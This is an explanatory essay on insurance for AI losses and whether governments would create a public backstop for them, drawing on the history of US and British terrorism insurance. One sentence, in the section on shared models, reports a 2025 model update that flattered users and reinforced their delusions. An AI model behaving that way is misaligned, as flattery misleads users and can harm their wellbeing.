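# Whether and when governments would create a public backstop for AI losses

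## What a public backstop is, and how AI losses are insured in 2026

A public backstop is a standing legal commitment by a government to pay part of a class of losses above a set level. Governments have made such commitments mostly for risks that private insurers would not carry alone. The US Congress created backstops for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002, and the British government created one for terrorism in 1993. As of early December 2026, no government had enacted a backstop for AI losses, although insurers were withdrawing from parts of that risk and several groups of experts had proposed one.

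People disagree about what would lead a legislature to pass a law creating a public backstop for AI losses. Some expect it only after a disaster. Others think that the AI industry could get it by bargaining, or that officials could prepare it in advance, and some doubt that it will ever pass. All of these forecasts start from the same facts about how a large loss passes from one payer to the next and which AI losses insurers were still willing to cover in late 2026.

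### How a large loss passes from payer to payer

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little human oversight) to schedule medication. A fault in the agent harms patients in dozens of hospitals, and courts order the company to pay $1 billion. The company pays the first $20 million itself. This is its retention, the part of a loss that a firm or insurer must bear before anyone else pays. Its liability insurer pays the next $180 million, which takes the policy to its limit. The insurer has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, so its reinsurers repay it $130 million of that.

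That leaves $800 million that nobody has promised to pay. The company pays its remaining $100 million and goes bankrupt, and the patients never receive the other $700 million.

If a law made the state pay 90 percent of such losses above $200 million, the state would pay $720 million, the company would pay the last $80 million and survive, and the patients would collect in full. The government may recover its money over the following years by charging insurers, policyholders or the whole industry, a process insurers call recoupment. Real schemes often set the threshold for each insurer or for a whole market instead of for one firm, but the layers are arranged in the same way.

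### Five meanings of "backstop"

People use the word for at least five arrangements, and these treat the missing $800 million very differently.

| Arrangement | What the government promises | Who pays the $800 million | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reinsurance | To repay insurers part of what they pay out above a threshold | Mostly the state, with insurers keeping a share | Insurers, and through them the company and the patients |
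| Indemnity | To pay the company's legal liabilities | The state | The company, and the patients, who can collect |
| Liability cap | That victims can recover no more than a fixed sum | The patients, unless someone else pays the rest | The company and its investors |
| Financing guarantee | To repay the company's lenders if it cannot | Still the company and then the patients, because the state's money goes to lenders | Lenders, and a company that can borrow more cheaply |
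| Ad hoc relief | Nothing beforehand | Taxpayers, if legislators vote the money after the loss | Whomever the legislators choose |

Only public reinsurance and indemnities are public backstops in the strict sense, because only under these has a government committed in advance to pay for the harm. The US terrorism law of 2002 provides public reinsurance. The Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear law of 1957, combined an indemnity with a liability cap. Putting public money behind a cap shifts to taxpayers much of the loss that victims would bear under a cap alone.

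Financing guarantees cause the most confusion in AI debates, because OpenAI's finance chief used "backstop" in that sense in November 2025, when discussing how to pay for data centres rather than for harm. Ad hoc relief is help that a government gives without having committed to it, so nobody can count on it in advance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the market for terrorism insurance collapsed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this froze large construction projects and grounded commercial aviation until the US government stepped in.

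### The retreat from AI risk

Most insurance for AI losses comes from policies that don't mention AI. Businesses hold general liability, professional liability and cyber policies that neither name AI as a cause of loss nor exclude it, so a claim involving AI may well succeed. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells its own AI policies and so has an interest in replacing silent cover. Still, there is little dispute that most cover for AI losses is silent.

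Silent cover makes insurers uneasy because they have collected no premium for the risk and cannot tell how much of it they hold. The policies also fit AI losses poorly. A typical cyber policy covers a data breach or a ransomware attack whether or not AI helped the attacker, but it does not usually pay when a chatbot's invented answer costs someone money, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Product liability insurance may pay when AI steers a vehicle, but not when an algorithm discriminates against job applicants. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL named four ways AI could cause a loss: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Each would involve different policies, and Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) notes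 that AXA XL did not say which policy would pay for which loss.

Insurers have so far responded to AI risk with exclusions, clauses that remove a named cause of loss from cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers, and its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one of them, form CG 40 47, removes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) from general liability policies where generative AI is the source. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley filed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its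 cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI played a part.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among them. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of the requests, a figure The Information reported on 23 April.

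These numbers count permissions to use exclusions, not customers who have lost cover. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. An insurer with an approved exclusion can add it to policies at the next renewal, wait until after the first expensive claim, or never use it.

People in the trade nevertheless describe a real change. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, said in November that insurers were writing AI out of policies faster than they were writing it in (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, called for narrower wording and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By December the trade press had turned to the lawsuits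 that the new clauses would provoke (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

Demand is not the obstacle. When the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries for a report of October 2025, more than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would have paid at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. The trouble lies in supplying it. The association applied a test that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner devised in 1982, which consists of nine criteria for whether private insurers can take on a risk. Generative AI did worst on three of them:

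- The maximum possible loss is too large, since one fault can reach many customers at once.
- The average loss is large and hard to pin down. CSIS lists losses from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's invented refund policy cost Air Canada up to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a range of about six orders of magnitude.
- The customer knows far more than the insurer about how it uses AI. Careless firms are then the keenest buyers, and firms with cover have less reason to take care.

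Better data could ease the second and third problems over time. The maximum loss is harder to address, because an insurer can know exactly how a fault would spread and still lack the capital to pay for it.

### What RAND found in the filings

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, read the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators to learn what insurers had put in writing. They also examined databases of AI incidents, records of federal lawsuits and state laws. RAND published their findings as *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* on 16 September 2026. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, describes the three groups into which they sorted the market.

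Some insurers exclude AI, either with the ISO forms or with their own wording. Berkley's exclusion for specialty lines also applies to what executives say about AI, so it would exclude a claim from a director whom shareholders sued for exaggerating the company's use of AI or disclosing too little about it. Other insurers expressly cover AI, which the industry calls affirmative cover. Munich Re covers losses from underperforming models, hallucination and bias, among other things. Coalition, a cyber insurer, offers much narrower cover, for AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfers prompted by deepfakes.

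The largest group of insurers has taken no position on AI losses. Their customers may reasonably expect them to pay, but whether they do will depend on policy wording that predates the technology. RAND judged that this silence leaves cover possible but makes a dispute more likely.

Two features of the method limit what follows from this. The researchers could identify the excluding insurers directly, but they inferred the silent group by elimination, so its size rests on an absence of paperwork. And they drew on filings in the admitted market, where state regulators license insurers and review their forms. No standalone AI policy had appeared there at the time of writing, although specialists were already selling such policies elsewhere. RAND also had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions. ISO's standard forms in general appear in more than 80 percent of US property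 and casualty policies, so adoption could spread quickly, but that is a statement about reach and not about what has happened. (Romanosky is also one of the co-authors of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the two accounts of silent cover are not fully independent of each other.)

The study's figures on lawsuits and incidents are more relevant to a public backstop than its classification of insurers. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits in one database, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents in another, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Neither category looks much like the events that proposed backstops would cover. Copyright settlements can be enormous, but they arise from a developer's own decisions about training data, and deepfake frauds mostly reach victims one at a time. The record to date explains why insurers are nervous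 about AI in general, but it is little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

### Specialist policies and the AI developers

Specialist insurers have begun to cover some of the losses that the exclusions leave uninsured. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) observed that start-ups were crowding into the market by January 2026. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and companies such as Armilla sell standalone AI policies. But these products cover at most $25–50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues, who are optimistic about this market, expect the largest businesses to want 10 to 100 times as much. The limits may well rise, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to grow as cyber insurance did.

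The gap is wider still for the companies that build the models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, as Sellers (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also warned investors there that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. Companies have legal reasons to list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, but it is better evidence that Anthropic could not buy enough insurance to cover one.

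EconoFact notes that some AI developers have considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can cost less than an outside policy and can pass some risk on to reinsurers, but it adds no money to the wider insurance market and doesn't help the developer's customers.

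Those customers are the deployers, businesses that use a model in their own products or operations, and contracts shift much of the risk to them. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The big developers make an exception for intellectual property claims, which they promise to cover, but CSIS found that the promise does not extend to harms such as wrongful death, discrimination or AI-driven fraud. These contracts in effect cap the developers' liability, but less fully than a statute could, because a contract binds only the customer who signed it and an injured third party can still sue the developer for the full amount.

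A hospital or lender that deploys AI may find that its insurer has excluded the risk and its supplier has disclaimed liability for it. This is a serious problem for the deployer, but it does not by itself justify public money, because many ordinary business risks are hard to insure, and insurers could in principle price a single hospital's mistakes once they had enough data.

### Why shared models lead to proposals for a state role

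The argument for public money begins with accumulation risk, which insurers fear because one event could produce claims under many policies at once. Suppose instead that claims are independent, and that an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in any year. The insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and in almost every year the total will fall between $70 million and $130 million. Premiums of $13,000 per customer would cover the claims in nearly all years.

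If all 10,000 customers instead depend on one AI model, with a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that harms them all, the average annual cost is still $100 million. But the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, against $130 million of premiums. Selling more policies does not help. With *n* independent customers and a claim probability *p*, the standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its average, is √((1 − *p*)/*np*), which shrinks as *n* grows. When a single fault triggers every claim, the fraction is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for any *n*.

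Real dependence lies somewhere between the two cases, and the market's concentration moves it towards the second. According to figures that Trout and colleagues cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for more than 80 percent of the business market for access to foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build. In 2025 OpenAI made one of its models more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Such a change reaches everyone who relies on the model at about the same time. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford one mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

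Besides a faulty model, RAND's list of mechanisms includes attacks that exploit the same weakness in many AI systems, and what it calls legal shock, where a court ruling suddenly makes a common practice grounds for suing hundreds of companies. Trout and colleagues add that many AI agents from different firms could interact in ways nobody designed, much as trading algorithms have set off sudden market crashes.

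Losses may be less correlated than the market shares imply. Each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a rival's model as a backup. This helps a lot in an outage, but less with a subtle error that nobody notices for months. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many systems, but none has yet caused a major loss. Insurers therefore have no claims history for this risk and are reacting to its structure, which they recognise from other risks.

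Insurers have responded by keeping limits low and excluding large outages and similar failures at the model provider. Although Trout and colleagues are enthusiastic about AI insurance, they also recommend such exclusions for now. Their plan for a mature market would therefore leave correlated losses without private cover at first, and both they and CSIS propose a role for the state in covering those losses.

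The main reason for a public backstop is the size of the potential losses. Trout and colleagues think that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They expect governments to provide most of the capacity for larger losses, such as those from an AI-enabled biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure. An insurer must hold enough capital to pay for a loss before it happens, and idle capital is expensive, whereas a government can borrow afterward and spread the cost over many years through taxes or recoupment.

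The precedents for a public backstop are nuclear power and terrorism. According to CSIS, private insurers would insure the lower layers of losses in those fields only if the government took the top layer. The comparison is loose in one important respect, because the Price-Anderson Act covers roughly a hundred nuclear reactors at known sites under a single regulator, while thousands of unrelated businesses use AI models.

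Some supporters want a backstop promised in law before a loss, because a government that pays only afterwards can compensate victims but may be too late to keep insurers from leaving. Trout and colleagues sketch a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage that goes on to cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Much of the extra cost would come from panic, with investors abandoning AI, businesses ceasing to adopt it, and insurers cancelling AI cover all at once, as they cancelled terrorism cover in 2001. The estimate of lost output comes from a scenario, not a forecast, and depends heavily on how far the panic spreads.

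## The view that a backstop will come only after a disaster

The simplest forecast is that governments will leave AI losses to insurers and courts until one loss is so large that insurers stop covering the risk. The best evidence for this comes from terrorism insurance. Britain and the United States each passed a law creating a terrorism backstop within fifteen months of an attack that had cost insurers more than any previous one. The IRA had bombed targets in mainland Britain since the 1970s, and a truck bomb had damaged the World Trade Center in 1993, but both governments acted only after insurers refused to keep covering terrorism.

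### Why a disaster can make a law possible

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why Congress takes up some ideas and ignores others for years. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy, and concluded that officials must see a condition as a problem they ought to fix, specialists must have a workable proposal ready, and the politics must favour action, which depends on elections, the public mood and organised interests. These three things develop largely independently, so a good proposal can wait a long time for all of them to be in place. A crisis or a change of government opens what Kingdon called a policy window, and somebody has to get a proposal adopted before attention shifts to other issues.

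Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the crises themselves in *After Disaster* (1997) and called them focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and rare, causes harm or raises the prospect of worse harm, and affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and industries have little chance to play it down. Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the event. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, for example, before it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

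Those theories apply to laws of every kind. Insurance adds another reason to expect no backstop before a disaster, because insurers often cover a rare risk without paying it much attention. Hillman (2002), in *Terrorism Insurance*, testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, that American insurers had thought terrorism so unlikely before 2001 that they neither identified nor priced it separately. The minister Neil Hamilton told the House of Commons that British policies had also included it at no extra charge, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament. While that lasted, businesses had cover and insurers had no reason to ask for help, so a public scheme would have addressed a problem that nobody had noticed. Most AI losses in 2026 similarly fell under silent cover, although insurers knew they were providing it.

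### How the United States got its terrorism backstop

The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused the largest insured loss on record at the time. Estimates that December ranged from $40 billion to $70 billion, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (King, 2001), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members of Congress. Insurers promised to pay and did not invoke their exclusions for acts of war. Few were in danger of failing. They had spread much of the loss among reinsurers, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (Woodall, 2002), the CRS account of the legislation. Hillman put the reinsurers' share at about two-thirds.

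Reinsurers were the first to stop covering terrorism because state regulators do not control the terms of reinsurance. A reinsurer could exclude terrorism when a contract came up for renewal, and most contracts expired at the beginning of January 2002. From then on, ordinary insurers held a risk they could no longer pass on.

Insurers could not drop terrorism cover as easily, because most states must approve changes to the policies that small and medium-sized businesses buy. In October 2001 ISO, which later wrote the standard AI exclusions, filed a terrorism exclusion in every state. It let an insurer pay nothing if an attack caused more than $25 million of damage in total. By 22 February 2002, 45 states had approved it. Regulators told the GAO that they mainly wanted to keep insurers solvent, because bearing a $25 million loss alone would have threatened any of 886 insurers, about 44 percent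 of those selling commercial cover. California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, which accounted for more than 35 percent of the commercial market, had not approved the exclusion. But those states let large, sophisticated buyers negotiate their own terms, so many big property owners there could lose their cover anyway.

The risk then reached property owners and, through them, their lenders. A bank that lends against a building usually requires the owner to insure it against all risks, so an owner without terrorism cover could be in default on a loan while paying every instalment on time. Hillman collected examples:

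- A New York contractor could not find terrorism cover at any price for a planned 30-storey apartment building, and its bank would not finance the project without it. The firm typically hired 500 construction workers for a job of that size.
- A property company whose old policy had covered its buildings for $1 billion, terrorism included, found one insurer willing to quote, for at most $25 million.
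- A would-be buyer of a building that brought in $75 million a year in rent had budgeted $750,000 for all its insurance. A terrorism policy alone would have cost $6 million, and the deal fell through.
- The lender to a shopping mall in the Midwest bought a $100 million terrorism policy itself and billed the owners $750,000 for it. The owners went to court and won a temporary order against paying.

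Many of these firms spoke to the GAO anonymously, and it could not verify each story. Hillman told Congress that the cases showed growing uncertainty but were not enough to draw firm conclusions from about the wider economy.

Insurers had asked for help long before these problems appeared. *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) recounts how executives went to the White House on 21 September 2001, ten days after the attacks, and proposed a national terrorism pool similar to the one Britain had set up in 1993. Officials feared that the pool would become permanent, that a single company run by the industry would have too much market power, and that the government would pay even for fairly small losses. The proposal failed, but it made a federal role central to the debate.

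GlobeSt's *Real Estate Leaders Tell Bush to Handle Insurance Issue* (2001) reports that in October nine associations of property owners and mortgage lenders also wrote to President Bush, urging him to act before policies lapsed on 1 January. The administration published its own plan, for a temporary programme, on 15 October. The House of Representatives passed a bill on 29 November, eleven weeks after the attacks. The Senate did not move as fast, so the reinsurers left before the United States had a backstop.

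### Why it took fourteen months

The House and Senate bills both contained a backstop, as Insurance Journal (2002) noted. The two chambers disagreed mainly about lawsuits. The House bill banned punitive damages (money awarded to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim) in cases arising from terrorism. It also limited damages for pain and suffering and capped lawyers' fees at 20 percent. Many Senate Democrats would not accept these limits, and the Senate adjourned in late December 2001 without passing a backstop bill.

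This argument was much older than the attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *Politics May Stall Aid for Terror-Hit Insurers* described it as part of a long Republican effort to limit the cost of lawsuits. A bill that everyone expected to pass was a good opportunity to advance that effort, and neither party wanted to concede an issue that would come up again in other legislation.

Congress could also wait. Business policies come up for renewal throughout the year, and insurers had to give notice before changing them, so Hillman estimated that an exclusion might take up to a year to reach every customer. The 1 January deadline passed without a visible collapse. The harm then built up slowly as policies were renewed, and there was no second attack to force a vote.

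Cost was a smaller point of dispute. House Republicans thought the administration's plan too expensive for the Treasury and wrote a bill that treated federal help as a loan. The Senate bill required no repayment, and the final act required some. On the day of the last vote, Senator Phil Gramm of Texas was still objecting that insurers would bear too little of the cost and taxpayers too much, according to the Congressional Record (2002).

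After a failed attempt in April 2002, four Democratic senators introduced a new bill on 7 June, and the Senate passed it 84–14 on 18 June. Negotiations with the House stalled again over lawsuits. Many Republican leaders were ready to leave the matter to the next Congress, but in October Bush began bargaining directly with Senate Democrats, according to the Coalition on Human Needs' *Congress Passes Long-Stalled Terrorism Insurance Legislation*. They agreed that courts could still award punitive damages but that the federal programme would not help pay them. Negotiators settled the remaining points after the November elections. The House approved the final bill by voice vote, the Senate passed it 86–11 on 19 November, and Bush signed it as the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) on 26 November 2002.

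In Kingdon's terms, officials had recognised the problem and had proposals ready within five weeks, and politics caused nearly all of the delay. This fits the view that a disaster produces a backstop, because the attacks seem to have settled whether there would be a law, and Congress then fought over what else it would contain. It also suggests that a policy window can stay open longer than the term implies, at least when businesses face the same problem at every insurance renewal.

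### How Britain created Pool Re

On 10 April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London. Durman (1992) reported in *Terrorist attack brings fear of ruin to the City* that insurers expected it to cost them £750 million. That was more than the £657 million the government had spent on compensation in Northern Ireland over the previous 24 years. British industry was then paying about £2 billion a year in premiums for protection against every other risk.

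Reinsurers paid most of the bill. Commercial Union, an insurer whose headquarters was caught in the blast, had reinsurance that limited its loss to about £15 million. Reinsurers such as Munich Re then decided they could not quantify the risk and refused to renew terrorism cover beyond the end of December. In November, British insurers gave notice that they would stop covering industrial and commercial property against terrorism from 1 January 1993.

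The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, later attributed the reinsurers' withdrawal to the bomb. Stuart Bell, who spoke for the Labour opposition, thought the bomb was only part of the reason. He told the Commons that reinsurance had become scarce worldwide after the Piper Alpha oil rig explosion, Hurricane Hugo and the San Francisco earthquake, and that the government's bill had less to do with terrorism than with that shortage. The minister in charge of the bill also mentioned the shortage. The bomb therefore hit reinsurers who were already short of capital and looking to reduce their risks. Reinsurers with more capital might have raised their prices instead of withdrawing.

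The Association of British Insurers lobbied cabinet ministers for several months and wrote to the Prime Minister, John Major, in early December. The Confederation of British Industry and the British Property Federation also wanted the government to step in. The House of Commons motion *Insurance Cover For Losses From Terrorism* (1992), which 24 MPs eventually signed, warned of shop closures and heavy job losses. Michael Heseltine, the trade minister, would have preferred a commercial solution. Insurers had first asked the government to copy Northern Ireland's compensation scheme, which would have cost far more in London.

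Major agreed by 17 December that the government would act as reinsurer of last resort. The Public Record Office of Northern Ireland (PRONI) holds the confidential minute that Heseltine sent him soon afterwards, and PRONI's *Insurance Against Terrorist Attacks* (1992) shows that the insurers would extend cover in return for a public statement and a private exchange of letters with officials. Heseltine expected the legislation to be short and "largely uncontentious". In a letter in the same file, the Northern Ireland Secretary worried less about the property market than about the IRA believing that its economic warfare was working. Few members of either party would have wanted to oppose a scheme that ministers could present as a defeat for terrorists.

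Heseltine announced the decision on 21 December 1992, ten days before cover was due to end. Insurers would put their terrorism premiums into a mutual company, Pool Re, and the government would pay once the pool and a levy on its members ran out. *Government shares bomb insurance* (Durman, 1992) reported that insurers, industry and property owners widely welcomed the decision, although the City's local authority complained that its premiums would double.

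Parliament had not yet voted on the scheme when another IRA bomb devastated Bishopsgate, also in the City, on 24 April 1993. The Commons debated the bill on 13 May. Labour fully supported it, and Bell teased the Conservatives for discovering the merits of intervention. According to Hansard, the House of Lords took the bill through all its stages in one day, 27 May, over the complaints of peers who wanted time to revise it. The act allowed the government to cover losses dating back to 1 January, including those from Bishopsgate.

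Parliament took more than thirteen months from the first bomb to pass its law, almost as long as Congress took after September 11. But British businesses never went without cover, because a government with a majority in the Commons could make a credible promise in December and legislate in May. American businesses had to wait for the statute itself, and for most of 2002 they had neither reinsurance behind their policies nor a federal commitment. How long businesses go uncovered may therefore depend more on a country's constitution than on the size of the shock.

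### The steps from loss to statute, and their equivalents for AI

Both backstops came about through the same five steps.

| Step | United States | Great Britain | What it would look like for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Claims of about $40 billion from one day's attacks | A bomb that cost insurers an estimated £750 million | One faulty model, or one attack using AI, produces claims under thousands of policies |
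| Withdrawal | Reinsurers exclude terrorism, and 45 states let insurers do the same | Reinsurers refuse to renew, and insurers give notice | Reinsurers exclude AI, and insurers start using the exclusions they have already filed |
| Stalled business | Lenders hold up property loans | Property owners face the whole risk from 1 January | Hospitals, banks and other customers turn away AI suppliers that cannot show cover |
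| United lobbying | Insurers, lenders and property owners press the White House and Congress | Insurers, employers and property owners press ministers | Insurers, AI developers and the businesses that use their models ask for a federal or national scheme |
| Statute | November 2002 | May 1993, after a promise in December | A law committing the state to pay part of later AI losses |

In this sequence, it matters most that the disaster comes before insurers withdraw. In both countries, insurers and reinsurers withdrew because they had just paid for the loss. An AI disaster in late 2026 would probably have begun in the same way, since most AI cover was still silent. But if insurers first adopt their exclusions widely, the next disaster will fall on victims and on businesses that have no cover. Those groups would ask for compensation for what they had already lost, and legislators could satisfy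 them with ad hoc relief. A later disaster may therefore resemble September 11 less, because there would be no sudden withdrawal for a backstop to reverse.

An AI loss might also fail Birkland's test of a focusing event, although a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a country would pass easily. A model that gave slightly wrong medical or financial advice for a year could do as much total damage, but people would discover the harm piecemeal, through audits and lawsuits, and would dispute how much of it AI had caused.

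Insurers could withdraw cover quickly. Regulators in 45 states approved terrorism exclusions within six months of September 11. State regulators had already granted most of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April 2026, without any catastrophe. Reinsurers would not need approval. Many of their contracts expire on 1 January, so a disaster in the autumn would leave a government a few months at most to respond before cover began to disappear.

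The comparison with terrorism insurance is weakest on stalled business. A missing terrorism policy could stop a building project at once because loan contracts required the policy and lenders could enforce that requirement. No requirement that general forces companies to insure their use of AI. CSIS points out that businesses routinely refuse suppliers who lack the right insurance, and gives the example of the Strait of Hormuz, where the loss of war-risk cover in March 2026 made the passage too great a financial risk for shipowners. But ships need insurance to enter most large oil ports, while a hospital that has lost cover for an AI tool can keep using it. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, some 60 percent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI, but they gave worries about errors as the reason, not a lack of insurance. Unless customers or lenders start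 demanding proof of AI cover, insurers could withdraw without causing the kind of halted projects that moved Congress to act on terrorism insurance.

Businesses would also find it harder to lobby together. Landlords and banks both wanted buildings insured, whereas AI developers and their customers each want the other to be liable when a model fails. A bill would also become part of the existing dispute over how far people can sue AI companies, much as the terrorism bill became part of the dispute over punitive damages.

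### Did the United States need the act?

The main objection to drawing lessons from TRIA is that the crisis it was meant to solve may have been small. If it was, lobbyists exaggerated some of the economic damage that is supposed to explain why insurers' withdrawal led to a new law.

Much of the evidence Congress heard came from interested parties. The Mortgage Bankers Association surveyed its commercial members in June 2002, and 25 firms replied. They said the lack of terrorism insurance had stopped $3.7 billion of deals that year and delayed or repriced another $4.5 billion, according to the American Land Title Association's *More Than $8 Billion In Commercial Property Deals Killed, Delayed Or Changed* (2002). In September the Real Estate Roundtable, a property lobby, counted more than 200 cancelled or slowed transactions worth $11.5 billion. ENR's *Survey* (2002) adds that 21 of the 28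 firms that responded had obtained terrorism cover that year, though most of their policies excluded chemical, biological and radiological attacks.

By 1 October the figure had grown again, and Bush said that more than $15.5 billion of construction projects could not go forward. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives and supported the bill, also gave a total of about $15 billion, but said that it consisted of property transactions and put construction at nearly $4 billion. The difference matters because postponing the sale of an existing office block puts few people out of work. None of these totals shows how many deals would have collapsed in an ordinary year, and 2002 was a weak year for commercial property anyway.

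The Federal Reserve, which had no stake in the bill, found much less disruption. Its *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey* of April 2002 covered 56 large American banks and 21 branches of foreign ones. Among the American banks that had received applications for loans on landmark buildings, stadiums and large malls since the attacks, 90 percent were rejecting them at about the same rate as before. Almost 80 percent said the insurance problem had changed demand little or not at all. Nearly three-quarters required terrorism cover on fewer than a tenth of such loans.

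The problem was serious for some lenders, which the averages do not show. Six of the American banks required terrorism cover on more than 90 percent of their loans for prominent buildings, and those six held about 8 percent of all commercial property loans in the country. Four foreign banks said they would very likely call in a loan, or refuse to renew it, if the borrower could not get cover. The survey also left out pension funds and buyers of mortgage-backed securities, and some of Hillman's stalled deals involved such investors. The two sets of evidence are compatible if the shortage did severe harm to a few very large city-centre projects and almost none elsewhere.

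Brown and colleagues tested the act's value by looking at share prices. They reasoned that if TRIA was going to rescue the industries its supporters named, investors should have bid up shares in those industries whenever the bill made progress. They chose thirteen pieces of news, from the first proposals in October 2001 to the signing in November 2002, and examined property and casualty insurers, life insurers, insurance brokers, banks, property investment trusts, builders, utilities and transport companies. For each firm they estimated

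*R*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢ*R*ₘₜ + Σ γᵢₐ*D*ₐₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *R*ᵢₜ is the return on firm *i*'s shares on day *t*, and *R*ₘₜ is the return on the whole stock market that day. *D*ₐₜ equals 1 on one particular day near the news and 0 otherwise, so γᵢₐ measures how far the share moved that day beyond what the market's movement would explain. Adding the γs over a few days around the news, then averaging across firms, gives the industry's abnormal return. The economists estimated the firms in each industry together because the same news reached all of them at once, and treating their movements as independent would have overstated the certainty of the results.

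Most of the significant results were negative. Over the eleven trading days centred on the act's final passage, property and casualty insurers lost an average of 2.95 percent, life insurers 4.68 percent and brokers 5.03 percent. Property trusts, banks and transport companies also fell. Builders showed no significant change, and utilities gained 2.39 percent in the days up to the vote but fell when Bush signed the act. The most awkward finding for the act's supporters is that shares in banks and property trusts, two of the groups the bill was supposed to save, rose on 20 December 2001, when talks in the Senate collapsed and the bill seemed to have failed.

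Brown and colleagues offer three explanations. The act required insurers to offer terrorism cover, so they could no longer refuse a risk they had chosen to avoid. Free federal reinsurance may have kept private reinsurers from returning with a better product. Investors may also have expected generous ad hoc relief after any future attack and seen the act as a narrower substitute. Other figures in the study also raise doubts about the act. Increases in commercial insurance prices had begun to slow in the third quarter of 2002, before it passed, and early in 2003 only about 20 to 30 percent of brokers' customers were buying terrorism cover.

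However, the share-price results are weaker than they first appear. The study used life insurers and brokers partly as comparison groups because the act affected them less directly, yet their shares fell further than those of property and casualty insurers. Investors may have thought the act was bad for insurance in general, as Brown and colleagues suggest, or something unrelated may have depressed insurance shares that month. The eleven days around the final vote include the day of the signing, so the study's two most important events are not separate tests. Bank shares also rose in June 2002 on news that the Senate bill was moving. And a law can lower the value of insurers while helping everyone else. The economists acknowledge that share prices do not necessarily measure the public good, although they think that prices in the industries the act was meant to help are a fair test of it.

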